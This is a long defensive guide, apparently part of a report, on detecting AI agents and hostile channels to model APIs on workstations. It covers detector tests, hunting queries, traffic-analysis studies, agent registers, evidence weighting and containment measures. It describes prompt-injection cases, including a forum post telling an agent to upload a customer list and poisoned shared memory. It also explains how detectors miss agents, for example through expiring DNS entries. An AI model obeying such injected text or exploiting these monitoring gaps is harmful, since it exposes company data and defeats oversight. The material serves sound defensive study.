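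If two programs behave identically but only one is an AI agent, a detector that uses only behaviour will classify them the same way. It will either miss the agent or wrongly flag the other program as one.

Canale and Soulis call this statement trivial. How much it matters in practice depends on how many twins and near-twins real machines contain, and they argue that developers' machines have many.

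The argument is about how agents differ from other software, but it also applies to hostile instructions. When an approved agent fetches a harmless post and then a hostile one of similar length, β and ι can be the same for both fetches until the agent acts, so the defender has to examine the message or wait for the action.

### A test on one workstation

Canale and Soulis tested the argument with Agent Detector, their open-source program for Windows. It lists 39 AI tools and has 184 entries for AI services. One rule, meant to catch home-made agents, flags any process that contacts a listed service and has a shell (a program that runs typed commands) among its child or grandchild processes.

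They compared it with three simpler detectors. A signature detector looked only for known program names. A narrow behavioural rule flagged any interpreter, such as Python, that held an outgoing connection on the usual HTTPS port and had a shell below it in the process tree. A broad behavioural rule applied the same test to any program.

The test set contained 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 benign workloads. A typical synthetic agent polled a real AI service every five seconds with an invalid key and sent a harmless command to a shell each time. The AI components included a script that called a model but had no tools. Three of the benign workloads were twins, which ran the agents' scripts but contacted services unrelated to AI, such as a package index. Canale and Soulis ran the whole set five times on one workstation with an ordinary user's rights, and counted the items that each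 detector flagged in most runs.

| Detector | Agents found (of 12) | Twins flagged (of 3) | Other benign workloads flagged (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow behavioural rule | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Broad behavioural rule | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged one other benign workload, an npm installation. On the same workstation, the broad rule also flagged a code editor and the Windows desktop program, both of which hold connections and start shells.

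Agent Detector's perfect score overstates how reliable it is. It found two of the 12 agents in only three of the five runs, and in five more runs with administrator rights it found 11 of the 12. Canale and Soulis had also corrected two faults after seeing earlier results from the same test set. With only 12 agents, the 95% confidence interval for the share detected runs from 74% to 100%, and they say the set is too small to rank detectors. The test does show that the name of the remote service can distinguish an agent from its twin.

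The test can't show whether Agent Detector separates hostile programs from harmless ones, because every synthetic agent was harmless. On that workstation, Agent Detector might have reported SesameOp as a program that contacts a model service, but it would report an employee's script the same way.

### Connections whose names have expired

Windows lists the remote address of each connection but not the service's name. Many AI providers use content-delivery networks, whose addresses also serve unrelated websites. For these providers, Agent Detector looks for the service's name in the DNS cache, the machine's temporary record of names it has looked up.

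Cache entries last one to five minutes, while a connection can stay open for hours. Canale and Soulis kept 12 connections open for six minutes each and scanned them every 15 seconds. Agent Detector identified the provider in 168 of 288 scans, and never after 295 seconds. An hourly scan would therefore usually miss an agent that keeps one connection open. Anthropic's API has its own address range, so Agent Detector can identify a connection to it without the cache.

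Scans can miss agents that connect only briefly. One synthetic agent made a call every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds later. Agent Detector detected it in 15 of 40 scans at random intervals, or about 38%. If scans were independent, five would have about a 90% chance of detecting the agent. At one scan an hour, however, that figure applies only if the agent keeps working through all five scans.

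### When both programs contact the same provider

The remote name distinguished the agents from their twins because the twins contacted other services. When malware and an approved agent both contact OpenAI, the name doesn't help, so the analyst has to rely on the program, its publisher, its parent process and its account.

A program's file name is weak evidence because anyone can change it. In Canale and Soulis's test, a copy of the Node.js interpreter renamed to updater.exe evaded the narrow behavioural rule. The file's location and hash are stronger evidence. If the program is an interpreter, the analyst also needs the script it ran, since a genuine copy of Python can run any script.

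Security software has to verify a publisher's signature, not just read the name in it. An early version of Agent Detector skipped this step, so it could have given a high-confidence identification to a program with a self-made certificate in a vendor's name. A valid signature doesn't cover everything the program loads, as the malicious libraries in Microsoft's genuine developer tools showed. Scripts that a company writes for itself often have no signature.

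A program's parent process is the process that started it. It is ordinary for a developer to start a coding agent from an editor. Shai-Hulud installed a GitHub runner from a package installation, which is an unusual way to set up a build machine, although legitimate installers also start other programs.

An analyst investigating a parent process needs a log of past process starts, because the parent may have already exited. The parent can also be legitimate but unexpected. An AI coding agent ran Canale and Soulis's tests, and in an early run Agent Detector correctly attributed one of the test programs to that agent, which spoiled the experiment.

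The local user account also needs careful interpretation. With administrator rights, Agent Detector found two AI services running under SYSTEM, a highly privileged Windows account. They belonged to Claude Desktop and OpenAI's Codex application, and they run whether or not anyone is using those products. If an analyst sees one active at night, it could be a normal part of the installation rather than a sign of an intruder.

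### Microsoft's hunting query

An unfamiliar program that calls a model API is a reasonable place to start an investigation. In its account of SesameOp, Microsoft published a query for finding such programs in the connection records of its security software. The query works in three steps:

1. Select connections to addresses ending in api.openai.com.
2. Count them by day, machine, program name and remote address.
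3. For each program name and address, add up the connections and count the distinct days and machines.

Over 30 days, a company might get a result like this one, with invented figures:

| Program | Machines | Days | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved coding tool | 140 | 22 | 310,000 |
| python.exe | 12 | 19 | 8,400 |
| A Visual Studio utility | 1 | 30 | 2,900 |

The utility deserves investigation first because only one machine runs it this way and it contacts OpenAI every day, including weekends. The explanation may be harmless, such as an extension a developer installed or a nightly test. The evidence of a compromise would be much stronger if the utility had loaded an unknown library, as in the SesameOp intrusion.

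The python.exe row is harder to interpret because it combines scripts from 12 machines, and one hostile script could hide among 11 useful ones. The query's final output omits the machine name, file location, publisher, parent process and user account, so the analyst has to look them up in the original records. Malware running under the approved coding tool's name would add little to a total of 310,000.

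The query also covers only one provider, so it would miss programs that call Gemini or an imitation of an AI service. SesameOp could connect through a web proxy, in which case the machine's connection record may show the proxy instead of OpenAI. A company that uses a proxy should run the same search on the proxy's logs.

According to Microsoft's technical description, SesameOp's loader left a marker file called Netapi64.start in a Windows temporary folder and logged its errors in another file there. Finding that marker would be much stronger evidence of malware than a connection to OpenAI, but this check would miss malware that uses a different file name.

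### Unusual requests and accounts

A provider, or a company proxy that decrypts traffic, can examine the requests themselves. Malformed requests helped expose the imitation service that Akamai studied, but a programming error, an outdated library or a private service with its own format can also produce them. Refused requests are similarly ambiguous. Canale and Soulis's harmless agents sent invalid keys every five seconds, and a forgotten program with an expired key would do much the same.

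Calls that store messages but never run a model are a better clue. SesameOp's account showed this pattern, which is strange for an application meant to get answers from a model.

Some legitimate programs also store or read messages without running a model. A backup tool copies old conversations, and a dashboard may only list them. Before OpenAI closed the Assistants API, programs that moved customers' data elsewhere presumably made many such calls. An application may also save messages overnight and run the model in the morning, so the provider should look at the account's longer history. The company can ask which application needs the stored messages.

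An unknown account is also worth investigating. It may belong to an attacker, an employee using a personal key, a contractor with a separate contract, or a new project that nobody has recorded. A known account doesn't prove that the program is legitimate, because NIK C2 can use the victim's own key.

### What Talos and Darktrace advise

For malware like CLOSEDQUORUM, the Talos researchers recommend looking for combinations of behaviour. SC Media lists their suggestions, each of which has an innocent counterpart:

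| Signal | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| An unfamiliar Windows program calls AI providers | An employee is trying a new tool or running one they wrote |
| Similar requests go to several models within a short time | A developer is comparing models, or software tries another provider after a failure |
| The same program or machine sends messages to Discord through a webhook, an address for automated posts | A build tool is reporting its progress to a team |
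| Known malware techniques appear, such as injecting code into another process | A debugger or security product is doing its normal work |

A developer's hobby project could easily produce the first three signals at once, so they shouldn't count as three separate reasons for suspicion. Process injection adds more to the suspicion, particularly if the program has no debugging or security function. The advice hasn't been tested in the field. Fetterman never saw the program complete a run, and nobody has shown how many false alarms the combination would cause.

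Text inside the program can provide further evidence, because some malware contains passages meant to stop an AI system from analysing it. Help Net Security reports that Talos traced one such technique to a named instructor who teaches red teaming (authorised attack exercises), then found it in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use in real attacks. Developers of ordinary business software have little reason to include such text, but on a security trainer's laptop it may belong to a legitimate exercise.

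Darktrace's demonstration with Claude Code's memory stores is a harder case. Darktrace presents it as a form of living off the land, in which an intruder uses tools the victim already has, and directs its detection advice at compromised company agents. Searching for unfamiliar programs would not help much, because the program and the provider could both be approved. A record of who changed the shared memory, which agents then read it and what they did next would probably be more useful. Changes to shared memory can also be benign, because agents and colleagues make them as part of their normal work.

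### What the agent does next

If an agent reads a forum, then opens a password file, then contacts an unfamiliar website, the sequence is more informative than any one of those events. To reconstruct it, a defender needs the agent's log of what it read and the machine's log of processes, files and network connections, with synchronized timestamps.

The time between a poll and an action can help a defender connect them. If an agent polls every 30 minutes, an unrelated action at a random moment has only about a 0.6% chance (10/1,800) of falling within ten seconds after a poll. If a program polls every five seconds, every action falls within five seconds of a poll, so the timing is not evidence of a connection. In both cases, the defender still has to find out who wrote the message.

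One heartbeat can also make an agent check an inbox, a calendar and a forum within a few seconds. A connection log may show all three just before the suspicious action, so only the agent's own record is likely to show which text led to the action. If the agent stored a hostile post in its memory, the action may come days later and have no close link to any poll.

A new action straight after a poll may be legitimate, since the owner may have added a task or an update may have given the agent a new tool. Comparing the action with the agent's permissions is more useful than checking only whether it is new. An agent with permission only to read a forum and post replies shouldn't start a file transfer, even if it did so last week. Neither check would detect a hostile message that triggers a familiar, permitted action, such as posting a reply that misleads readers.

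Credential access deserves attention because it could cause serious harm, but legitimate programs access credentials too. A browser opens its own password store, backup software may copy that store, and a coding agent reads the API key it needs.

Agent Detector, for example, reads other programs' memory to look for AI settings, filters out the values of any keys and records only their names. Canale and Soulis warn that reading memory this way can trigger alerts in security software. An analyst should ask which secret the program accessed and whether its job required it. A forum-reading agent needs its forum key but has no obvious need for the browser's saved passwords.

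### What encrypted traffic reveals

An agent's steps can leave a recognisable pattern in the size, direction and timing of encrypted packets. For example, a web search produces a burst of traffic when the results arrive and another as the agent writes its summary.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, built a system called AgentPrint to recognise such patterns. They divided each recording into short time slices, counted the packets and the amount of data in each slice, and trained a neural network on the results. AgentPrint achieved an F1 score of 0.866 in identifying 50 agents. F1 combines precision P, the share of identifications that are right, with recall R, the share of cases found:

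F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

That score comes from a closed-world test, in which all the traffic belonged to agents the system had learned. When Zhang and colleagues added unfamiliar agents, the median score for the known ones stayed above 0.80. They chose prompts that triggered each agent's distinctive functions, which probably made the task easier. They studied traffic between users and vendor-hosted agents, so the result may not apply to agents such as OpenClaw that run on the user's machine.

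In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) identified which of ten models had produced a response. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the recall for each model, was 97.7%. They also identified the task of a group of agents, with accuracy of up to 90.7%, and could still recognise tasks from the traffic of only one agent in the group.

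These scores also come from favourable conditions. Pouryousef and colleagues ran downloadable models on their own server, although the title refers to cloud services. They assumed that the observer had examples of every possible answer and could tell where each interaction began and ended. They also give two different totals for their usable group recordings, 2,838 and 3,970. Their categories are models, kinds of prompt and tasks, so a high score doesn't show that an observer could recognise a hostile instruction.

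Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) come closer to that question in *ANT*. They recorded 3,114 agent runs, 416 of them involving cybersecurity misuse, on machines they controlled. They hid the network addresses, so the methods were tested largely on behaviour without identity. All 13 methods separated malicious runs from benign ones with more than 90% accuracy, yet seven found fewer than half of the malicious runs.

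The contradiction arises because few of the runs were malicious. The test set had 189 benign and 20 malicious runs, so labeling every run benign would have been 90.4% accurate. One of the methods, AWF, had the same accuracy and detected 3 of the 20 malicious runs.

A better method, Deep Fingerprinting, found 17 and wrongly flagged 2 of the benign runs. At the same rates, a network with 5 hostile programs among 10,000 would produce about 4 correct alerts and 106 false ones. The test was easier than real use because the methods had trained on other runs of the same tasks.

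Li and colleagues found that detectors often miss malicious work that resembles ordinary work. The runs they labelled malicious included attacks on a practice website, which a security tester might perform with permission. The label describes the task and doesn't show whether the person who ordered it had the right to order it.

Traffic analysis also poses a privacy risk. Zhang and colleagues tried to infer which of 12 occupational groups people belonged to from the mix of agents they used. The correct group was among the system's top three guesses for 73.9% of simulated users and 69.1% of 49 real participants, compared with 25% for random guesses. A company that uses such methods to find intruders could also learn private information about its staff.

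### Identity first, or richer behaviour?

The reasons for starting with identity are mostly practical. Agent Detector's scan takes about 154 milliseconds and can identify which program contacted which service. Traffic analysis needs a recording point on the network and a trained classifier, and it produces a probability without identifying the process or user responsible.

But lists of known services and tools go out of date. An earlier version of Agent Detector's list lacked one of Anthropic's address ranges. In a separate test, Agent Detector missed an agent that reached its model through an unlisted intermediary, but both behavioural rules flagged it. Behaviour can therefore reveal programs that a list misses, although the same rules would also have flagged a harmless program that behaved the same way.

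Canale and Soulis tested only simple behavioural rules. They suggest that a richer detector could check whether a model's reply arrives in many small pieces, or use the link between the end of a reply and the agent's next command. They also suggest continuous logging, with a rule that flags a process if it looks up a model provider's domain name and then starts a shell. This would catch short-lived agents without depending on the DNS cache, but they haven't tested it.

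The richer signals might expose malware like SesameOp, which ran commands after contacting OpenAI but never received a model's reply. They would be less useful against a hostile post read by an approved agent, because the agent's model still replies and the agent still acts on the reply. Checking identity is therefore a sensible way to find unknown programs, but for approved agents the content of the next command matters more than whether it followed a reply.

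A fair test of richer behaviour would give the same approved agent both harmless and hostile messages while keeping its program, account and provider unchanged. Researchers would then measure how many hostile messages the detector caught from the agent's later actions, and how often it flagged harmless ones. Neither Canale and Soulis nor the three traffic studies ran this test.

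## Deciding and acting when the evidence is mixed

Suppose a security analyst finds four machines that contact api.openai.com every 30 minutes:

- The approved agent reads a customer forum and sends the support team a summary, on the schedule its owner declared.
- The employee's script is a few dozen lines of Python that sort mail. It uses the employee's personal OpenAI key, and nobody approved it.
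- The malware runs inside a developer's utility and collects an intruder's orders through an outside account, as SesameOp did.
- The exposed agent is a second copy of the approved agent. It has just read a forum post telling agents to upload the company's customer list to an outside website.

| Evidence | Approved agent | Employee's script | Malware | Exposed agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing and endpoint | Every 30 minutes, OpenAI | The same | The same | The same |
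| Company's register of polling agents | Matching entry | No entry | No entry | Matching entry |
| Program on the machine | Signed product in its usual folder | Python running a readable script | Developer's utility with an unknown library | Signed product in its usual folder |
| Account | The company's | The employee's | Unknown to the company | The company's |
| Requests to OpenAI | Ordinary prompts | Ordinary prompts | Stored messages, no use of a model | Ordinary prompts, one containing the hostile post |
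| Actions after the poll | Sends a summary | Moves mail | Runs the intruder's commands | Sends a summary, or tries to open the customer list |

One check is enough to separate each pair:

| Pair | Check |
|---|---|
| Approved agent and employee's script | Register |
| Approved agent and malware | Register |
| Exposed agent and employee's script | Register |
| Exposed agent and malware | Register |
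| Employee's script and malware | Files the program loaded |
| Approved agent and exposed agent | Agent's log of what it read |

The register check works only if the analyst compares the program's file and location with those in its entry, because malware can copy an approved agent's name. Checking the account is a weaker test, because malware such as NIK C2 can use the victim's own key.

### Combining the evidence

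An analyst who doesn't yet know which program is which can extend the earlier odds calculation for a timing alert to several clues. The new odds after one clue become the old odds for the next:

new odds = old odds × (share of hostile programs with the clue / share of benign programs with the clue)

In the earlier example, 5 of the company's 10,000 polling programs are hostile, so the odds are 5 to 9,995. Suppose 90% of the hostile programs and 3% of the benign ones are missing from the register. A hostile program is then 30 times as likely as a benign one to be missing, so a missing entry raises the chance that a program is hostile from 0.05% to about 1.5%.

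The analyst then learns that the program uses an outside account. Suppose 80% of hostile programs do this, whether or not they are in the register, compared with 2% of all benign programs. The likelihood ratio appears to be 40, which would raise the chance that the program is hostile to 38%.

That figure is far too high because it counts much of the evidence twice. An employee who writes a script without telling anyone will often use a personal key too, so a missing entry and an outside account tend to occur together in harmless programs. If half of the unregistered harmless programs use outside accounts, the correct ratio is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and the chance rises only to 2.3%.

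An unknown library inside a developer's utility is much stronger evidence. Suppose it appears in 50% of the hostile programs that have the first two clues and in 0.5% of the benign ones. The ratio is 100:

| Clues found | Hostile programs left | Benign programs left | Chance of being hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9,995 | 0.05% |
| Missing from the register | 4.5 | 299.9 | 1.5% |
| Also uses an outside account | 3.6 | 149.9 | 2.3% |
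| Also loaded an unknown library | 1.8 | 0.75 | 71% |

The employee's script has the first two clues but no unknown library, and the missing library lowers the chance that the script is hostile from 2.3% to about 1.2%. The 30-minute interval doesn't change that chance if hostile and benign programs are equally likely to use it.

These percentages are invented, and few companies could measure their own. The method is still useful with rough guesses, because the analyst has to ask how often a harmless program with the earlier clues would also have the next one.

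The calculation estimates whether a program is hostile, so it would clear the exposed agent. For that machine, the analyst should compare the agent's actions with its permissions. The agent was not permitted to upload the customer list, whether it obeyed the post or made a mistake.

### The register of polling agents

The register extends the record of entitlements described earlier to every program that polls. An entry for the forum agent might look like this:

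| Field | Entry | Mismatch to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of customer support | The owner has left the company |
| Program | Product, version, publisher and file location | The same name in a different folder |
| Account | The support team's OpenAI project | A personal or unknown account |
| Instruction source | Task file signed by the support team; forum posts are only material to summarise | Orders from a new chat account |
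| Schedule | At most 48 polls a day | 96 polls a day |
| Permitted actions | Read the forum, send summaries to the support team | Opening the customer list |

Official guidance supports keeping such a register. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, tells organisations to keep a trusted registry of agents, regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and deny access to any agent or key that isn't in it. Denying access would keep the employee's script out of company systems that check the registry, but the script could still call OpenAI with a personal key unless the network blocked the call.

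If a company has 200 polling agents and spends 15 minutes reviewing each agent's register entry every quarter, the reviews take 200 hours a year, or about five working weeks. Investigating mismatches takes additional time. Software can compare file locations and keys automatically, but someone who knows the agent's job has to decide whether its permitted actions are still right.

Entries go out of date when a vendor updates the program, someone replaces a key or an agent gains a new tool. There is also no settled standard for what an entry should contain. Booth and colleagues ask which details are essential to an agent's identity and whether they should stay fixed or change with each task. NIST plans to adapt its main catalogue of security controls for agents and published a concept paper on the project in August 2025. In October 2026 the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super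 Intelligence Systems*, still listed the versions for single agents and groups of agents as proposals, and the only outline there covered predictive AI.

Unregistered programs are a bigger problem. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's estimate that security teams see roughly a third of their organisation's AI use, although the vendor sells tools for finding the rest. Agents may add to this unseen use by leaving behind scripts and scheduled tasks, some of which call a model and can create more scripts and tasks.

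Canale and Soulis model this growth. Let X be the number of unapproved items, such as scripts, in month t, and A the number of employees using unapproved agents:

Xₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ + σφ)Xₜ + ρAₜ

Here δ is the share of items that disappear each month because the company removes them or people abandon them. Each agent user creates ρ items per month, a fraction φ of the items are agents, and each of those agents creates σ more items per month. If σφ is greater than δ, the number of items grows exponentially. In one example, raising δ from 5% to 15% a month stops the exponential growth, but the total still settles at ten items per employee.

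The parameters are illustrative, and Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ. They don't claim that any organisation is above the threshold. But the model suggests that a yearly inventory could miss many items, since agents can create them between reviews.

Employees are more likely to declare a script if doing so doesn't automatically lead to a ban. Agent Detector shows the user a notice about company policy and records that the user acknowledged it. It doesn't block the program, because Canale and Soulis think that blocking without first seeing what people use pushes them towards less visible tools. A notice is a poor first step for suspected malware because an intruder watching the machine might see it.

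### Five responses, from cheap to expensive

An analyst can often act before the investigation is complete, starting with measures that are easy to reverse:

| Response | What it achieves | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the logs | Keeps evidence that might expire or that someone might delete | Storage and staff time |
| Suspend the schedule | Prevents the next poll | Delays work and may not stop a task already running |
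| Revoke the credential | Ends access with that key from any machine | Stops every other program that uses the key |
| Isolate the machine | Cuts off malware and any second channel it has | The user loses a working computer, and other infected machines stay connected |
| Ask the provider | May identify the account, recover its records or close it | Takes time, reveals the incident and depends on the provider |

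Logging has to be in place before an incident. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, found that only 20% of them logged or audited the agents' actions. The joint guidance recommends denying agents write access to logs and having a person review any request to delete them.

The analyst should save a copy of the employee's script, ask the employee about it, and suspend it if it handles customer data. The company can't revoke a personal OpenAI key, but it can ask the employee to do so and can revoke the script's access to company mail.

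With the malware, the analyst should preserve the utility, the configuration file beside it and the unknown library. In the SesameOp intrusion, Microsoft found that the configuration file specified which library the utility loaded. The analyst should then isolate the machine and contact OpenAI early, even though asking the provider is last in the table, because only OpenAI can disable the outside account's key. The analyst also has to look for other infected machines, since the SesameOp attackers had web shells elsewhere in the network.

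The right response to the exposed agent depends on what it did. If it read the post and sent an ordinary summary, the analyst should preserve its log and check its memory for the hostile text. If it tried to open the customer list, the analyst should suspend it and revoke any credentials the post could have led it to misuse. Restarting it with the same memory could repeat the problem, so the owner should restore a version saved before it read the post.

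These steps require a working way to stop an agent. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to consider live monitoring and mechanisms to interrupt or halt agents. The owner should test the stop control beforehand, including whether it ends tasks already in progress.

### A wrongly stopped agent or an open channel

Suppose p is the chance that a channel is hostile, L is the loss if the company leaves it open and C is the cost of stopping a legitimate program. If stopping it would prevent the whole loss, the company should stop it when:

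p > C / (C + L)

Let L be $50,000. If pausing the employee's script costs $100, the threshold is about 0.2%, and the script's 1.2% chance of being hostile justifies a pause. If isolating the laptop costs $1,000, the threshold is about 2%, so the same evidence doesn't justify isolation. The malware's 71% chance exceeds both thresholds.

If stopping an agent that controls deliveries to a hospital costs $20,000 and the loss from a hostile order is still $50,000, the threshold for stopping it is about 29%. That loss could be much larger, which would lower the threshold. The company could reduce the cost of a stop by having staff ready to take over the work.

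The joint guidance recommends that organisations make agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default. It also recommends keeping part of the service running when something fails, which suits an agent whose shutdown would cause serious disruption. The hospital's agent, for example, might continue reporting stock levels while a person approves each delivery.

An agent's attempt to do something forbidden is a better trigger for an automatic stop than its reading of a hostile post. Stopping at every hostile post would be impractical on a public site. The Moltbook agent in the earlier example would stop about 11 times a day, and anyone could disable a company's agents by publishing suspicious text where they would read it.

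False alarms also do longer-term harm. Canale and Soulis warn that a detector that interrupts every software build would lose its users' trust within a day. Employees who expect needless interruptions may start ignoring the warnings or hiding their tools.

### Giving an agent fewer permissions

Even if the analyst never finds out whether a message was hostile, the company can reduce the possible loss by following the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its job requires. If the forum agent can't access the customer list, it can't upload the list, whatever it reads.

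This principle is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary software. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that one language model can perform many functions, and that the person giving it a task may lack the expertise to write an access policy.

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) tests a system that makes a plan from the user's objective alone, then checks each tool call against that plan. In replays of recorded AgentDojo runs, this cut attack success by about 93%, but at least 15% of harmless tasks needed a tool that the plan had left out. With AgentDojo's simpler tool filter, 6.5% of attacks still succeeded, but the filter did not reduce the agent's usefulness.

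Without a defence, attacks on the recorded agent succeeded 45.7% of the time. A newer agent followed the hostile instruction in none of 20 live runs, so there were no successful attacks for a defence to reduce. Twenty runs are too few to show that the newer agent is safe, because an agent that obeyed 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of refusing all 20.

*NOMOS* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for Progent, a defence that uses a language model to write a new policy for each task. Progent reduced attack success from 46.5% to 5.6%, but the share of harmless tasks the agent completed fell by 16.7 percentage points because the policies were sometimes too narrow for their tasks. *NOMOS* instead turns a written policy into fixed rules and checks them before the agent runs. Fixed rules should suit a polling agent's routine checks, and the agent's owner can take the rules from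 the register.

### Approval for consequential actions

Some agents need permissions that could do serious damage if misused. The joint guidance recommends human approval before high-impact actions, such as deleting critical records or sending data out of the network. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because a misled agent could otherwise decide that its own action doesn't need it.

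Approval works badly if people have to give it constantly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of damage to files by agents and found that problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, some of them the same cases, the request didn't explain the command's effects. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure.

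An agent that asked for approval at every half-hourly heartbeat would send 48 requests a day, some of them while its owner was asleep. If it asked only before consequential actions, and one heartbeat in a hundred led to such an action, the owner would get about one request every two days. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes one way to reduce requests, used in OpenAI's Codex, which lets actions inside a sandbox proceed and asks only when an action would cross the sandbox's boundary. If a request arrives at night, the agent should wait for an answer rather than go ahead after a time limit.

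The request should also give the reviewer enough information to judge it. A request to "post a reply to the forum" looks routine, but the reply may contain names that the agent just copied from a private file. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an approval screen that links a proposed action to the agent's earlier ones and shows their combined consequence. Where possible, the screen should also show whether the action can be undone.

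### Limiting outbound connections

A firewall that lets the forum agent contact only OpenAI and the forum would block an upload to the outside website named in the hostile post. It would also record the attempt, from which the analyst could infer that the agent had probably obeyed the post. But the agent could still leak data in a forum reply, so the owner should also limit what it can read or require approval for its replies.

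Outbound limits are particularly useful against malware, which isn't subject to the agent's approval steps or rules. On a machine that needs access to OpenAI, the company would have to combine these limits with the gateway described earlier, because malware like SesameOp uses the same endpoint.

The owner can apply all three measures if the exposed agent returns to work before the analyst has determined what happened. For the first week, the owner could let the agent read only the forum, allow connections only to OpenAI and the forum, and hold each summary until a member of the support team approves it. The joint guidance recommends expanding an agent's access in stages, based on continued evaluation. If the agent tries to open the customer list again, the attempt will fail and the owner will have a log of what the agent read beforehand.
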